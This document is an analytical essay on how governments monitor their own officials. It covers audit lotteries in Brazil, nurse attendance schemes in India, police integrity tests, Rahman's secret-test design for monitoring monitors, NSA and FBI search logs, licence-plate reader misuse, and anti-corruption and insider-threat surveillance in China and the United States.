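In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) worked with the CGU, Brazil's federal audit agency, to raise the risk of an audit for some municipalities and not others. In May 2009 a lottery picked 120 municipalities, and the CGU wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual audit risk from about 5% to 25%. When the auditors came, the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing was about 10 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 18%, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 points lower than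 the comparison group's 32%. A one-in-four chance of being audited that year was enough to change many officials' behavior.

The same increase in audit risk had no visible effect on health workers, though they had plenty of room to improve. About half of households said community health workers came less often than the required monthly visit, and 63% said the local health post was not usually open when it should have been. Zamboni and Litschig point to differences in punishment and evidence. Purchasing officials can go to prison, while an absent nurse can at worst lose her job. Purchasing also leaves paperwork that can convict someone, whereas a patient who found the clinic closed has only her word against the staff's. Families receiving cash benefits mostly followed the rules with or without extra audits, probably because neighbours and programme managers can easily see how many children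 a family has.

Zamboni and Litschig estimate that perhaps 40% of the money involved in corruption was actually lost. They also cannot rule out that officials hid their fraud better, moved it to funds outside the CGU's remit or waited until the risk fell again. But they estimate that even if only a tenth of the money involved was lost, the programme saved about $6 million, while the extra audits cost $1.2 million.

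*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that the lottery had picked before with others facing their first audit. Those with a past audit had 8% less corruption in relative terms, so most of the corruption remained. Acts of mismanagement did not decline.

Under a lottery, a past audit does not change the odds of another, but Avis and colleagues suggest it still mattered because mayors did not know how often audits would happen and learned from experience, including that of others. Where local media could report on a neighbour's audit, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. In their model, fear of such legal action explains 72% of the fall in corruption, far more than voters replacing bad mayors.

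The audits may have had little effect on officials below the mayors. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied the same programme's effect on municipal bureaucrats. In the short run, they found improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

Officials can also respond to audits by avoiding whatever the auditors check most closely. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits in Chile made procurement officers use fewer auctions, although auctions bring more competition between suppliers. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and so found twice as many infractions. An officer could therefore reduce her risk of punishment by giving the contract directly to a firm she already knew. In Brazil, the extra audits had instead led officials to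 make fewer purchases with restricted competition. Choosing whom to audit at random is not enough if the audit penalises the more honest procedure.

### The nurses' exempt days

Monitoring can also fail after it has started to work. In the Indian district of Udaipur, government nurses were often absent from their small rural clinics. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, by Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, describes a scheme that was extremely effective at first, in which a non-governmental organisation recorded the nurses' attendance and the government promised to punish the worst absentees.

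After a few months, the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count against them. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it no longer had any effect. The records were as good as before, but supervisors were excusing the absences. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, concludes that such schemes are quickly undermined if supervisors have any discretion over the incentives.

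An independent organisation kept the records but could not punish anyone. The administration could, but had little wish to. The regress of monitors was a problem here even without bribery, because a supervisor who has to keep remote clinics staffed has good reason to avoid a quarrel with the nurses. *Deal with the Devil*, a study by Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna of attendance monitoring elsewhere in India, reports the same reluctance at every level of government. Fear of discord was partly justified, because staff at the monitored health centres became less satisfied and new nurses were harder to recruit. Weak enforcement does not always ruin a scheme, though, since attendance at those centres improved for most of the pilot.

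The nurses' attendance also did little for patients in Udaipur. Even while the scheme kept nurses at work, the clinics had on average fewer than one patient at any moment.

### Staged wallets and staged suspects

An audit needs something to check. If a police officer takes $200 of the $900 in a drug suspect's pocket and writes $700 on the form, that form is the only document, and the only witness is the suspect, whom few will believe. An integrity test avoids this problem by staging the opportunity to steal, so investigators know in advance what an honest officer would report.

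The simplest version uses a wallet:

1. Investigators choose an officer, either at random or because someone has complained about her.
2. They put marked banknotes in a wallet, write down the amount, and leave it where she will find it.
3. They watch what she does.
4. They check whether the wallet reaches the police property clerk with all the money still in it.

A test with a staged suspect takes more work. An undercover investigator plays a drug dealer and carries a counted sum of cash, perhaps in a room with hidden cameras. A colleague makes sure the officer being tested gets the call. After she searches the man, investigators compare the money she hands in with the money he was carrying, and her written account with any recording.

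Secret integrity tests have a long history in New York. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), an economist's paper, quotes a 1978 account by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. He describes wallets dropped near randomly selected patrol officers, and fake gambling operations that investigators set up to see whether officers would demand protection money. Honest officers also joined corrupt groups as informants. They were few, but Sherman thought they may have deterred others, because no one could be sure who would keep quiet.

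New York City returned to integrity tests after a scandal in the early 1990s. Police arrested Michael Dowd, an officer who had been dealing drugs, and the mayor appointed a commission under a former judge, Milton Mollen. The commission reported in 1994 that the department's internal investigators had failed badly, partly because their superiors feared the publicity a corruption case would bring. The department rebuilt its internal affairs bureau and made integrity tests routine, including random tests of officers nobody suspected.

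Targeted tests should produce more failures than random ones because investigators aim them at officers who may well be corrupt. Random tests put every officer at risk of being tested, but their results are hard to interpret. A low failure rate might mean that officers are honest or that they have learned to spot a planted wallet. The programme would fully succeed without catching anybody if every officer passed because she treated every wallet as a possible test.

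Integrity tests can deter the customs officer with little surveillance. Suppose investigators pose as smugglers and make one of every ten bribe offers she receives. If accepting a staged bribe always leads to punishment, she has a 10% chance of being caught each time she accepts an offer, which is enough to deter her from taking the $20,000 bribe. Nobody needs to monitor her phone, her bank account or even the other nine offers. Investigators need to stage only a few offers if genuine ones are rare.

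The usual objection is entrapment, meaning that the state creates a crime and then punishes someone for it. New York law allows entrapment as a defence when officials actively induce an offence by someone not otherwise disposed to commit it, but merely providing an opportunity does not count. Leaving a wallet on the pavement therefore seems to be permitted. An investigator who begs an indebted officer to accept $50,000, and raises the offer each time she refuses, comes much closer to entrapment.

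The legal rule doesn't settle the moral objection to these tests. Someone who would have had an honest career because she never met a large temptation may fail a test and lose her pension. It seems fair to reply that police officers regularly meet real temptations of this kind, and that a good test should copy those and go no further. This reply is more convincing for a test involving cash in a suspect's pocket than for an elaborate scheme that no real criminal would attempt.

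A ruler could also use integrity tests to punish officials who tolerate dissent. He could send someone to criticise him in front of an official, then see whether the official reports the conversation. People who fear such tests will stop trusting one another. Integrity tests threaten liberty far less when investigators may stage only specified crimes, such as theft and bribery.

### Testing the monitor

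Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2007, asked in his prize lecture who will guard the guardians. The question goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a jealous husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Hurwicz applied it to institutions in general. Economists can design rules that work well if somebody enforces them, but the enforcers have interests of their own.

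Rahman published an answer in 2012 and illustrated it with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to check. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none.

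An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose Bob is paid $100 for each night he reports correctly, he would give up $5 to avoid counting, and Ann takes money on one night in ten. If he counts, he is always right and comes out $95 ahead. If he skips the count, he averages $90 by always reporting that all is well, or $10 by always reporting a mismatch. Counting is his best choice, even though Ann never watches him do it.

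If Ann sticks to the deal literally, Bob loses his pay when he reports a mismatch caused by a waiter stealing on a night when Ann took nothing. He will still report mismatches as long as he thinks each one is probably one of Ann's tests. But if Ann tests him on 10% of nights and a waiter steals on one in five of the others, real thefts cause mismatches on 18% of nights, and Bob does better to keep quiet. The tests therefore have to be more common than the crime, unless Ann can confirm a real theft afterwards and pay Bob for reporting it too.

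Rahman gives many examples of similar arrangements. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on baggage scans to see whether screeners are paying attention. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the patrols. In the customs case, an inspector could slip footage of staged bribes into the pile a reviewer has to watch. If the reviewer misses three of them, the inspector knows the reviewer isn't checking.

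A second example in the paper adds a worker, Friday, whom Robinson is supposed to monitor. Their employer usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. She pays Robinson only when his report matches what she told Friday to do. If she asks Friday to shirk one time in ten, Robinson's reward for correctly reporting it has to be ten times his cost of monitoring, and if she asks one time in a hundred, it has to be a hundred times. When tests are rarer, less work is lost but the rewards have to be bigger, and Rahman accepts that real employers can't pay without limit.

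His general result explains why Robinson does not need a monitor of his own. If Robinson departs from his instructions in a way that is undetectable from the results, his reports must still expose a shirking worker as reliably as proper monitoring would, so the departure does no harm. Any departure that weakens the monitoring can be detected statistically, and payments tied to secret tests can discourage it. The proof requires some conditions, such as a limited number of possible actions.

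### Who sets the tests?

The result depends on secrecy. If Friday tells Robinson what the employer asked him to do, both can rest and Robinson still gets paid. Rahman replies that they have no positive reason to share the information, so staying silent remains a stable outcome. This argument is less reassuring when police officers have worked together for years, or when someone in internal affairs warns a friend that the next drug dealer she arrests will be an actor in an integrity test.

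The scheme also depends on an employer who sets the tests honestly and pays what she promised. Rahman shows that neither Robinson nor Friday could take her place. Robinson would never confirm that Friday had worked if he had to pay Friday himself, and Friday would cheat on the tests if he set them, to avoid paying Robinson. The regress of monitors therefore ends only because the theory assumes that the employer is trustworthy.

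The Udaipur nurses had no such person above them. After the Mollen report, New York's mayor appointed a commission to oversee the police department's anti-corruption work, though it could not issue subpoenas itself. Brazil's CGU is probably closer to what the theory requires. It audits local officials but answers to the federal government, chooses whom to audit by public lottery, and sends auditors in teams that stay only briefly. These safeguards don't help much if the corruption is in the federal government.

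Still, whoever runs the tests needs much less power than someone who monitors everything. Ann only needs to know what she took from the till, and the customs inspector only needs to know which bribes were staged. Neither learns what Bob or the officer does outside work. The remaining danger is that Ann could steal the money herself. If she shares the restaurant with a partner, she can take money from the till and, when Bob reports it missing, say it was a test. She could not use that excuse if she had to leave a sealed note describing each test beforehand with someone her partner also trusts.

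## Logging how officials search surveillance databases

Many governments already hold enough information to track people, including stored messages, phone records and photographs of passing cars. A police officer with a password can look up his ex-wife as easily as a suspect. The computer system can record his searches, so his supervisor can deter this misuse without monitoring his private life.

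An audit log automatically records each use of a system. A typical entry contains the user's name, the time, the search term and a reason the user typed in. Suppose an officer searches for a car at 11.52 on a Saturday night and gives "robbery" as the reason. A reviewer can later check whether the car appears in any robbery file, whether the officer was on duty and how often he has searched for the same car. If the car belongs to his ex-wife and appears in no robbery file, the reviewer already has most of the evidence against him.

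A search log records what officials do only when they use the state's power over someone else, so it reveals nothing about their personal calls or time off work. A search is almost certain to be recorded, but someone still has to review the entries and act on them.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

In August 2013, Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA how often its staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported twelve confirmed cases since the start of 2003. Eight were "LoveInt" cases, involving a current or former partner. One employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair, and used the NSA's systems to collect calls on that number, recording her husband in the process. Another spent about five years listening to the calls of foreign women, including one he was sleeping with.

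Audits uncovered four of the twelve cases. Five came out through a polygraph test or the employee's own admission, and one because a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls. The letter doesn't explain how the other two came to light.

Audits could catch misuse quickly. A serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a review of the logs caught him four days later. But an employee who looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 went undiscovered until 2011, when he reported it himself before a polygraph. Polygraph examiners would have had little left to find if audits had been catching most misuse, so the true total was probably higher than twelve. Auditing may have improved over the decade, since all four cases it caught date from 2005 or later. But in 2011, an employee who had been entering the phone numbers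 of foreigners she met socially was discovered only because she mentioned it during an unrelated investigation.

Seven of the twelve resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them, and the letter records no prosecutions. Losing a career is a serious penalty for most people, but a much lighter one for someone about to retire.

The employee who looked up his girlfriend in 2004 also tried his own home number, and the system blocked that search because the number belonged to an American. When software can recognise a forbidden search, blocking it is better than logging it. But the system couldn't block the search for his girlfriend, because she was a foreigner and the system existed to search for foreigners.

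### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too. The FBI can search its share of the database for that American by name, phone number or email address. It needs specific facts suggesting that the search will return foreign intelligence, but it does not need a warrant.

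For years the FBI broke this rule on a large scale. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. Staff who misunderstood the rule made many of them, and "batch jobs", which run many search terms at once, multiplied their mistakes. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, ruled that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution and found its records of searches for Americans inadequate. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a 2022 opinion in which the same court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on people arrested during the George Floyd protests and on January 6 suspects.

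The number of searches then fell steeply. The 2022 figure below comes from a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The other figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies.

| Period | FBI search terms for Americans | Main rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Prior approval for sensitive searches, introduced in 2021–22 |
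| Dec 2022 – Nov 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly break the rules |
| Dec 2023 – Nov 2024 | 5,518 | From April 2024, a new law required prior approval of every search for an American and an audit of each within 180 days |
| Dec 2024 – Nov 2025 | 7,413 | First full reporting year under the 2024 law |

The 2024 law also put some existing FBI rules into statute, such as requiring staff to type a justification for each search and to opt in to including Section 702 data.

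These ODNI counts include each distinct search term only once per period, however many times FBI staff use it, so an agent who looked up his wife's email address every day for a year would add one to the total. Batch jobs inflate the counts, because if one term in a batch of fifty is for an American, all fifty count as searches for Americans.

Compliance also seems to have improved. HSToday carried an FBI announcement that 96% of searches followed the rules after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, 14% better than in the bureau's first audit. The fact sheet lists a 98.9% compliance rate for searches about Americans after the 2024 law. As a rough comparison, a 4% error rate on 119,383 search terms would mean nearly 4,800 violations, and a 1.1% rate on 7,413 would mean about 80, with most of the drop coming from fewer searches.

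Several officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were very concerned about the decline in searches, because staff might be skipping searches they ought to run and missing threats. ODNI attributes the low numbers partly to individual caution. An agent can get into trouble for an improper search that appears in the log, but the log doesn't show the searches he should have made and didn't, so strict review can deter useful searches as well as abuse.

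The inspector general found that most of the remaining violations were administrative errors such as typing mistakes. However, it relied on the Justice Department's own lawyers to decide which searches broke the rules, and it had only one year of data under the new law. It would not conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

### Searches outside the log

The government claims in a fact sheet that officials review 100% of the FBI's searches for Americans. But officials can review only the searches that the system records as searches for Americans, and in March 2026 the surveillance court found that there was a way to search for Americans without creating that record.

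Suppose an analyst searches for a foreign suspect, gets ten thousand messages, and filters them to show only those involving one particular American. She sees much the same messages as if she had searched for the American, but without the approval, written reason or log entry required for that search. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the New York Times reported that the court treated this filtering as a search of the American and ordered the agencies to rebuild their tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. The official figures may therefore overstate the fall in actual searches, though nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

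The fact sheet, released eight days after the ruling, didn't mention it. By law, the government had to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but it had published neither when two senators complained in late October. The Justice Department had reportedly appealed.

The FBI also weakened one of its own reviewers. The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance* relayed a New York Times report that the director, Kash Patel, had closed the Office of Internal Auditing, which the bureau set up after a 2020 order to check compliance with the surveillance rules. According to the inspector general, the office was demoted rather than closed. Its staff learned in March 2025 that it would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The office had long been short of staff, with more than a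 dozen vacancies. The March 2026 fact sheet still lists the office as a reviewer.

Reviews continued after the change, since lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division also check every recorded search for an American. But the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so both sets of reviewers ultimately answer to the attorney general. The surveillance court is more independent, though it relies heavily on what the department reports.

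The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension, but collection has continued because the court had already approved another year of it, until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a renewal bill the House passed in April that included monthly outside reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November Congress had not decided whether to put a renewal in the annual defence bill.

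Much of the dispute is about whether the FBI should need a judge's warrant before it searches collected messages for an American. The government says no, because it collected the messages lawfully. Locke Step argues that a log is a poor substitute for a warrant, because nobody swears to a log entry. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, contained seventeen significant errors and omissions. An inspector general could find them because officials had set out their case in detail and sworn to it. That is a fair point about evidence, though the judges who approved the applications did not catch the errors.

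### Licence-plate readers

Automated licence-plate readers are cameras, usually on poles or patrol cars, that photograph passing vehicles and turn the plates into searchable text. Flock Safety, an American company, runs one of the largest networks and lets police forces search each other's cameras. An officer who types in a plate can often see where the car has been over the past month, which may reveal where its owner lives, works and spends the night.

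In 2023, the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used the system to search for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times over about four months. The log recorded every search, so investigators could later count them, but it did not stop him from continuing. In a small department, the reviewers usually answer to the chief, so a log that only they read is unlikely to restrain him.

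In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer in 2026 with misusing Flock to look up someone he was dating and that person's former partner. They alleged that he made 179 searches in two months and entered "investigation" as the reason. The department's own checks missed the searches, but the person he was dating discovered them on a website that lets people look up plates in published Flock logs.

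Flock announced automated checks in 2025, including alerts about suspicious searches and filters that block some searches when the stated reason would break state law. Software could easily flag 164 searches for one car with no case attached. Suppose a department runs 10,000 searches a month, ten of them abusive, and the software flags eight of those along with 1% of the honest ones. A reviewer would then have about 108 alerts to read instead of 10,000 entries. Only about one alert in thirteen would involve abuse, so an alert justifies checking the file but not disciplining anyone. The alerts also need to go to somebody outside the department, because a police chief who uses the database to stalk his ex would otherwise receive the alerts about his own searches.

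False entries are harder to deal with. If a filter blocks the word "immigration", officers learn to type "investigation" instead. An officer who looks up his ex-wife once, under the number of a genuine case, will probably not trigger any alert. Even the user's name can be wrong. In early 2025 a federal drug agent ran immigration searches with the login of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, so the log recorded them under the detective's name. Requiring a case number and a second proof of identity makes false entries harder to create, but reviewers still have to compare some entries with the case files.

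### When superiors approve of the search

An official who searches a database to stalk someone breaks his department's rules, so the department has some reason to punish him once it reads the log. His superiors have no such reason if they wanted the search.

In May 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman and logged her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety, but documents released later showed that deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the foetus. An internal reviewer who shared the sheriff's view would have found nothing in the log to report. The search caused a scandal only because journalists obtained the log.

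In a similar case from the FBI's records, before the reforms, an analyst ran a batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners might be trying to influence it. Justice Department lawyers later judged that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to satisfy the rule. An analyst who sincerely believes such a search is proper has no reason to hide it, and a supervisor who agrees will approve it. Reviewers from another office can catch the mistake, but only while the rules forbid such a search and the reviewers remain free to object.

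Publishing logs lets the public object to the search policy as well as to individual officers. But a drug dealer could learn from a full log that detectives are looking for his car. A department could publish the number of searches and the stated reasons for them, withhold the license plate numbers, and notify the people it searched for once an investigation is over. A court or an outside inspector could see the full log.

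### The tyrant test and a reply

In his "tyrant test", Ferguson judges a surveillance technology by what a tyrant could do with it, however well its present owners behave. He assumes that someone in charge will abuse any new surveillance power, and works backwards to the checks that would still restrain them. His model is the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. A technology passes only where legislatures, courts and local communities have real authority over it and individuals have rights they can enforce.

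An audit log fails as a safeguard if only the police chief reads it. It works better if an outside body can read it, suspend an officer's access and order the deletion of data, and if people whose records were wrongly searched can sue.

Section 702 looks worse than the FBI's search figures suggest if we consider what a ruler who ignored the search rules could do. Between 2023 and 2025, the FBI's count of search terms for Americans fell by 87%, but the estimated number of foreign targets across all agencies rose from about 269,000 to 350,000, so he would have more material to search. He would still be slowed down because each agency can search only its own holdings, and the FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets. To search the rest, he would have to change that arrangement or get the other agencies to cooperate.

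People who favour regulated use can reply that the test gives too much weight to the worst case. A tyrant could also misuse tax records and hospital files, which no government can do without. Searches also do good. ODNI estimates that the FBI used 786 of its search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as the possible victim of a cyberattack. Regulation has some record of working, since the DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the FBI's past violations and bringing about the reforms. A tyrant willing to break the rules on searches would presumably also break a ban on the database.

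Much of this reply is right about governments that still obey their courts, but it is weaker about the tyrant. If searches of the database are merely logged, he has years of everybody's messages or movements on his first day in office, including those of people who had no reason to hide anything at the time. If the database was banned, he has only what he collects after taking power.

Deleting records is at least as important as logging searches of them. New Hampshire requires police to delete licence-plate records within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are already looking for. A stolen car still sets off an alert, but no officer can look up where his ex-wife drove last week, and neither can anyone who later takes control of the police. But detectives also can't look up where a murderer's car went if they identify it only the next day.

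## Governments that monitor their own officials: China and the United States

Outside reviewers can restrain officials who misuse a database because the reviewers don't answer to them. But when monitors answer to the ruler, he can decide what they look for and whom they leave alone. China probably runs the largest system of this kind. For more than a decade, the United States has monitored staff who handle secrets. In 2025, a news report alleged that officials had begun using AI to find employees hostile to the president.

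### China's discipline commissions

China investigates its officials through two bodies that share offices and staff. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection belongs to the Communist Party and polices its roughly 100 million members. The National Supervision Commission, created in 2018, covers everyone who exercises public power, including judges, managers of state companies and village leaders, whether or not they belong to the party. The head of the party commission sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of top leaders led by Xi Jinping.

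Investigators can hold a suspect without access to a lawyer under a power called *liuzhi*. The 2018 law capped this detention at six months. Amendments that took effect in June 2025 allow eight months in the most serious cases, and investigators may restart the time limit once if they discover another major offence. Investigators detained about 38,000 people this way in 2024.

Far more people receive lesser punishments. The commissions disciplined 610,000 people in 2023, 889,000 in 2024 and 983,000 in 2025. The last two figures come from *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* (Cao, 2026). If the 2025 punishments were spread evenly across party members, each member would have about a 1% chance of being punished in a year and, at that rate, about a 26% chance over a thirty-year career. These estimates are rough because the total includes people outside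 the party.

The numbers have since levelled off but remain high. UDN's *陸官場大清洗 前三季68萬人受處分、省部級及以上官員105人* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says 680,000 people were punished in the first nine months of 2026, about 3,000 more than in the same months of 2025. More than two-thirds worked in villages, companies and other posts outside the main official ranks, while 105 held provincial or ministerial rank or above, up from 41 a year earlier.

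Most cases end mildly. In the first nine months of 2025, half of the commissions' interventions were criticism, a warning talk or a request for an explanation, and 4.8% fell into the harshest category, for suspected crimes, according to Central News Agency's *中國前3季90省部級高幹遭立案調查 比2024全年還多* (2025). China Daily's *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged just over 26,000 people with duty-related crimes in the first eleven months of that year. Frequent, moderate punishment is roughly what research on deterrence favours. But the probability of detection can't be calculated from these totals, because nobody knows how many officials took bribes without being caught.

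### Zero Trust and its successors

Some Chinese counties have tried to find corrupt officials with software. Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019), an article in the South China Morning Post, describes Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's discipline bodies. It could draw on more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped an official's relatives and friends, then looked for a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in any of their names. It estimated the chance that the event involved corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a threshold. It could also check satellite images to see whether a funded village road had been built.

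This came fairly close to near-total monitoring of an official's financial life, and also covered friends and family who held no public office. Since 2012 it had helped catch 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

The result doesn't show that Zero Trust caught more people than ordinary investigators would have. The software ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country. Chen also reports that the wider campaign had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people since 2012, so an even share for 1% of the country would be about 14,000. The 30 places may have had fewer officials than average, since they were poor and remote. One of the software's researchers said it was right in most cases but gave no error rate. He also said it was bad at explaining its conclusions, so a person had to work closely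 with it.

By 2019 several local governments had switched the system off, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua in Hunan province. Corrupt officials may have been protecting themselves, but Chen's evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers were anonymous and none of the local governments responded to him. One researcher said only that the governments might not feel comfortable with the technology. Some officials had also objected that no law gave a computer the right to search sensitive databases, which is a reasonable complaint whatever their motives.

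Mayang is a counterexample to the premise that near-total monitoring brings control, because the monitored officials could shut the system down. The researchers had chosen isolated places partly to avoid provoking resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. A determined central government could presumably have overruled a county. A discipline official in Jiangxi said no officials wanted to provide data, but they usually did after "a bit of pressure".

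Later systems seem to have a narrower purpose. Early in 2026, eight national agencies issued guidelines for using AI to flag signs of bid-rigging in public tenders, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. In Zhejiang province, software had already flagged suspicious tenders that led investigators to Feng Jiang, a manager of state assets. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off the people judging their bids, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. A local investigator said his office couldn't look at every project, so the software supplied leads for people to follow up. Checking tenders doesn't require information about what officials' relatives buy.

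In *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, the blogger jeffxiong uses Schneier's distinction to defend Zhejiang's monitoring, arguing that it targets officials and leaves ordinary citizens alone. But this defense leaves open who decides which officials investigators pursue after the software flags them.

### Did the campaign reduce corruption?

Some of the best evidence that it did comes from land sales. The economists Ting Chen and James Kung studied more than a million sales by local governments between 2004 and 2016. Firms linked to the families of Politburo members had paid less than half what other firms paid. After Xi sent inspection teams to a province or replaced its party secretary, the discount shrank by about 30% to 45%. Because the study measured prices rather than the number of people punished, investigators could not have produced this result simply by opening more cases.

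The evidence on whether the campaign targeted rivals is mixed. Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu studied which officials it brought down in its early years and concluded that it was mainly a sincere effort to remove corrupt ones. But personal ties to Xi Jinping seemed to protect people, while ties to other top leaders did not. Both findings can be true if investigators mostly pursue real corruption but avoid people close to Xi Jinping.

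Fear also changed how honest officials worked. In *Frightened Mandarins* (2022), the political scientist Erik Wang found that local bureaucrats proposed fewer land development projects after investigations began around them. Some of the missing projects may have been corrupt, but Wang argues that officials avoided productive work too, because a development project almost always involves some irregularity that an investigator could use against them.

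More recent events make the campaign look more political. Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026) reported that the purges had left October's meeting of the party's Central Committee with its lowest turnout since Mao Zedong died in 1976. Two months earlier, the party had removed Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, after a corruption investigation. He may well have been corrupt, but removing such a powerful man also warned every other general. Neither fact shows whether the party mainly wanted to punish corruption or to keep the generals in line.

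The party doesn't separate the two aims. Its disciplinary rules punish both bribery and "improper discussion" of the central leadership's policies. According to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026), the October meeting made strengthening the party politically the "overarching principle" of its discipline and called on members to rally around the leadership with Xi at its core. An investigator who punishes an official for criticising Xi's economic policy is therefore enforcing the rules as written.

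### American insider-threat monitoring

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. The next year President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with classified networks to set up a programme against "insider threats", meaning employees who might leak, spy or sabotage. A national task force wrote common standards, and in 2012 the White House told agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks.

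Monitoring software on these networks can record keystrokes, capture screens, copy files and read email and chat. It might send an alert when an analyst who works on Iraq downloads thousands of cables about Latin America. Staff in a central office then compare the alert with personnel and security records, and decide whether to question the analyst or call the FBI. Employees generally have to accept this monitoring to use the network.

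The programmes usually target people who move secrets where they should not go. The order also says that the programmes must not seek to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But those laws give little protection to an employee who takes classified evidence of a crime to a newspaper. Monitoring that stops leaks can therefore protect senior officials from exposure, including those who have broken the law.

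Monitoring also misses leakers. Edward Snowden took a huge collection of NSA files in 2013, before the agency had installed its newest monitoring software at his site in Hawaii. A decade later Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some deliberately did not report all they knew. More recording would not have helped much, since his superiors already had enough information to act.

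### Looking for hostility to the president

In early 2025, Donald Trump put Elon Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team. That April, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had told managers the team was using AI to monitor staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams. The software would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, and for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission.

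Two unnamed people described what the appointees had told managers, and a third, familiar with the EPA, gave a similar account. None of them claimed in the article to have seen the software at work, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using it. An appointee may have exaggerated, or wanted to frighten people.

The EPA first said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it in personnel decisions made with DOGE. That did not answer the question about surveillance. The agency then told The Daily Beast that the report was "categorically false" and that it was not monitoring phone calls, meetings or calendar entries. The list did not include email or chat messages, where software would find most of what people write about the president.

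Several groups have requested records under freedom-of-information law. American Oversight (2025) did so within days, and the privacy group EPIC (2025) followed in late April and early May. PEER (2026), a group that represents environmental staff, asked the EPA in March 2026 for any keyword lists, sentiment markers or scores for employees' "ideological neutrality". Those records could largely settle the matter, but no answer has become public.

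The files released so far concern other uses of AI. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes documents on using AI to repeal regulations and guidance, and says that most of the group's requests still lack a meaningful response. Democracy Forward has sued two other departments for records, including records on the surveillance of employees. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) reports that in September the EPA withheld its assessments of high-impact AI tools in reply to a separate request about chemical safety. The public record therefore neither confirms the allegation nor rules it out.

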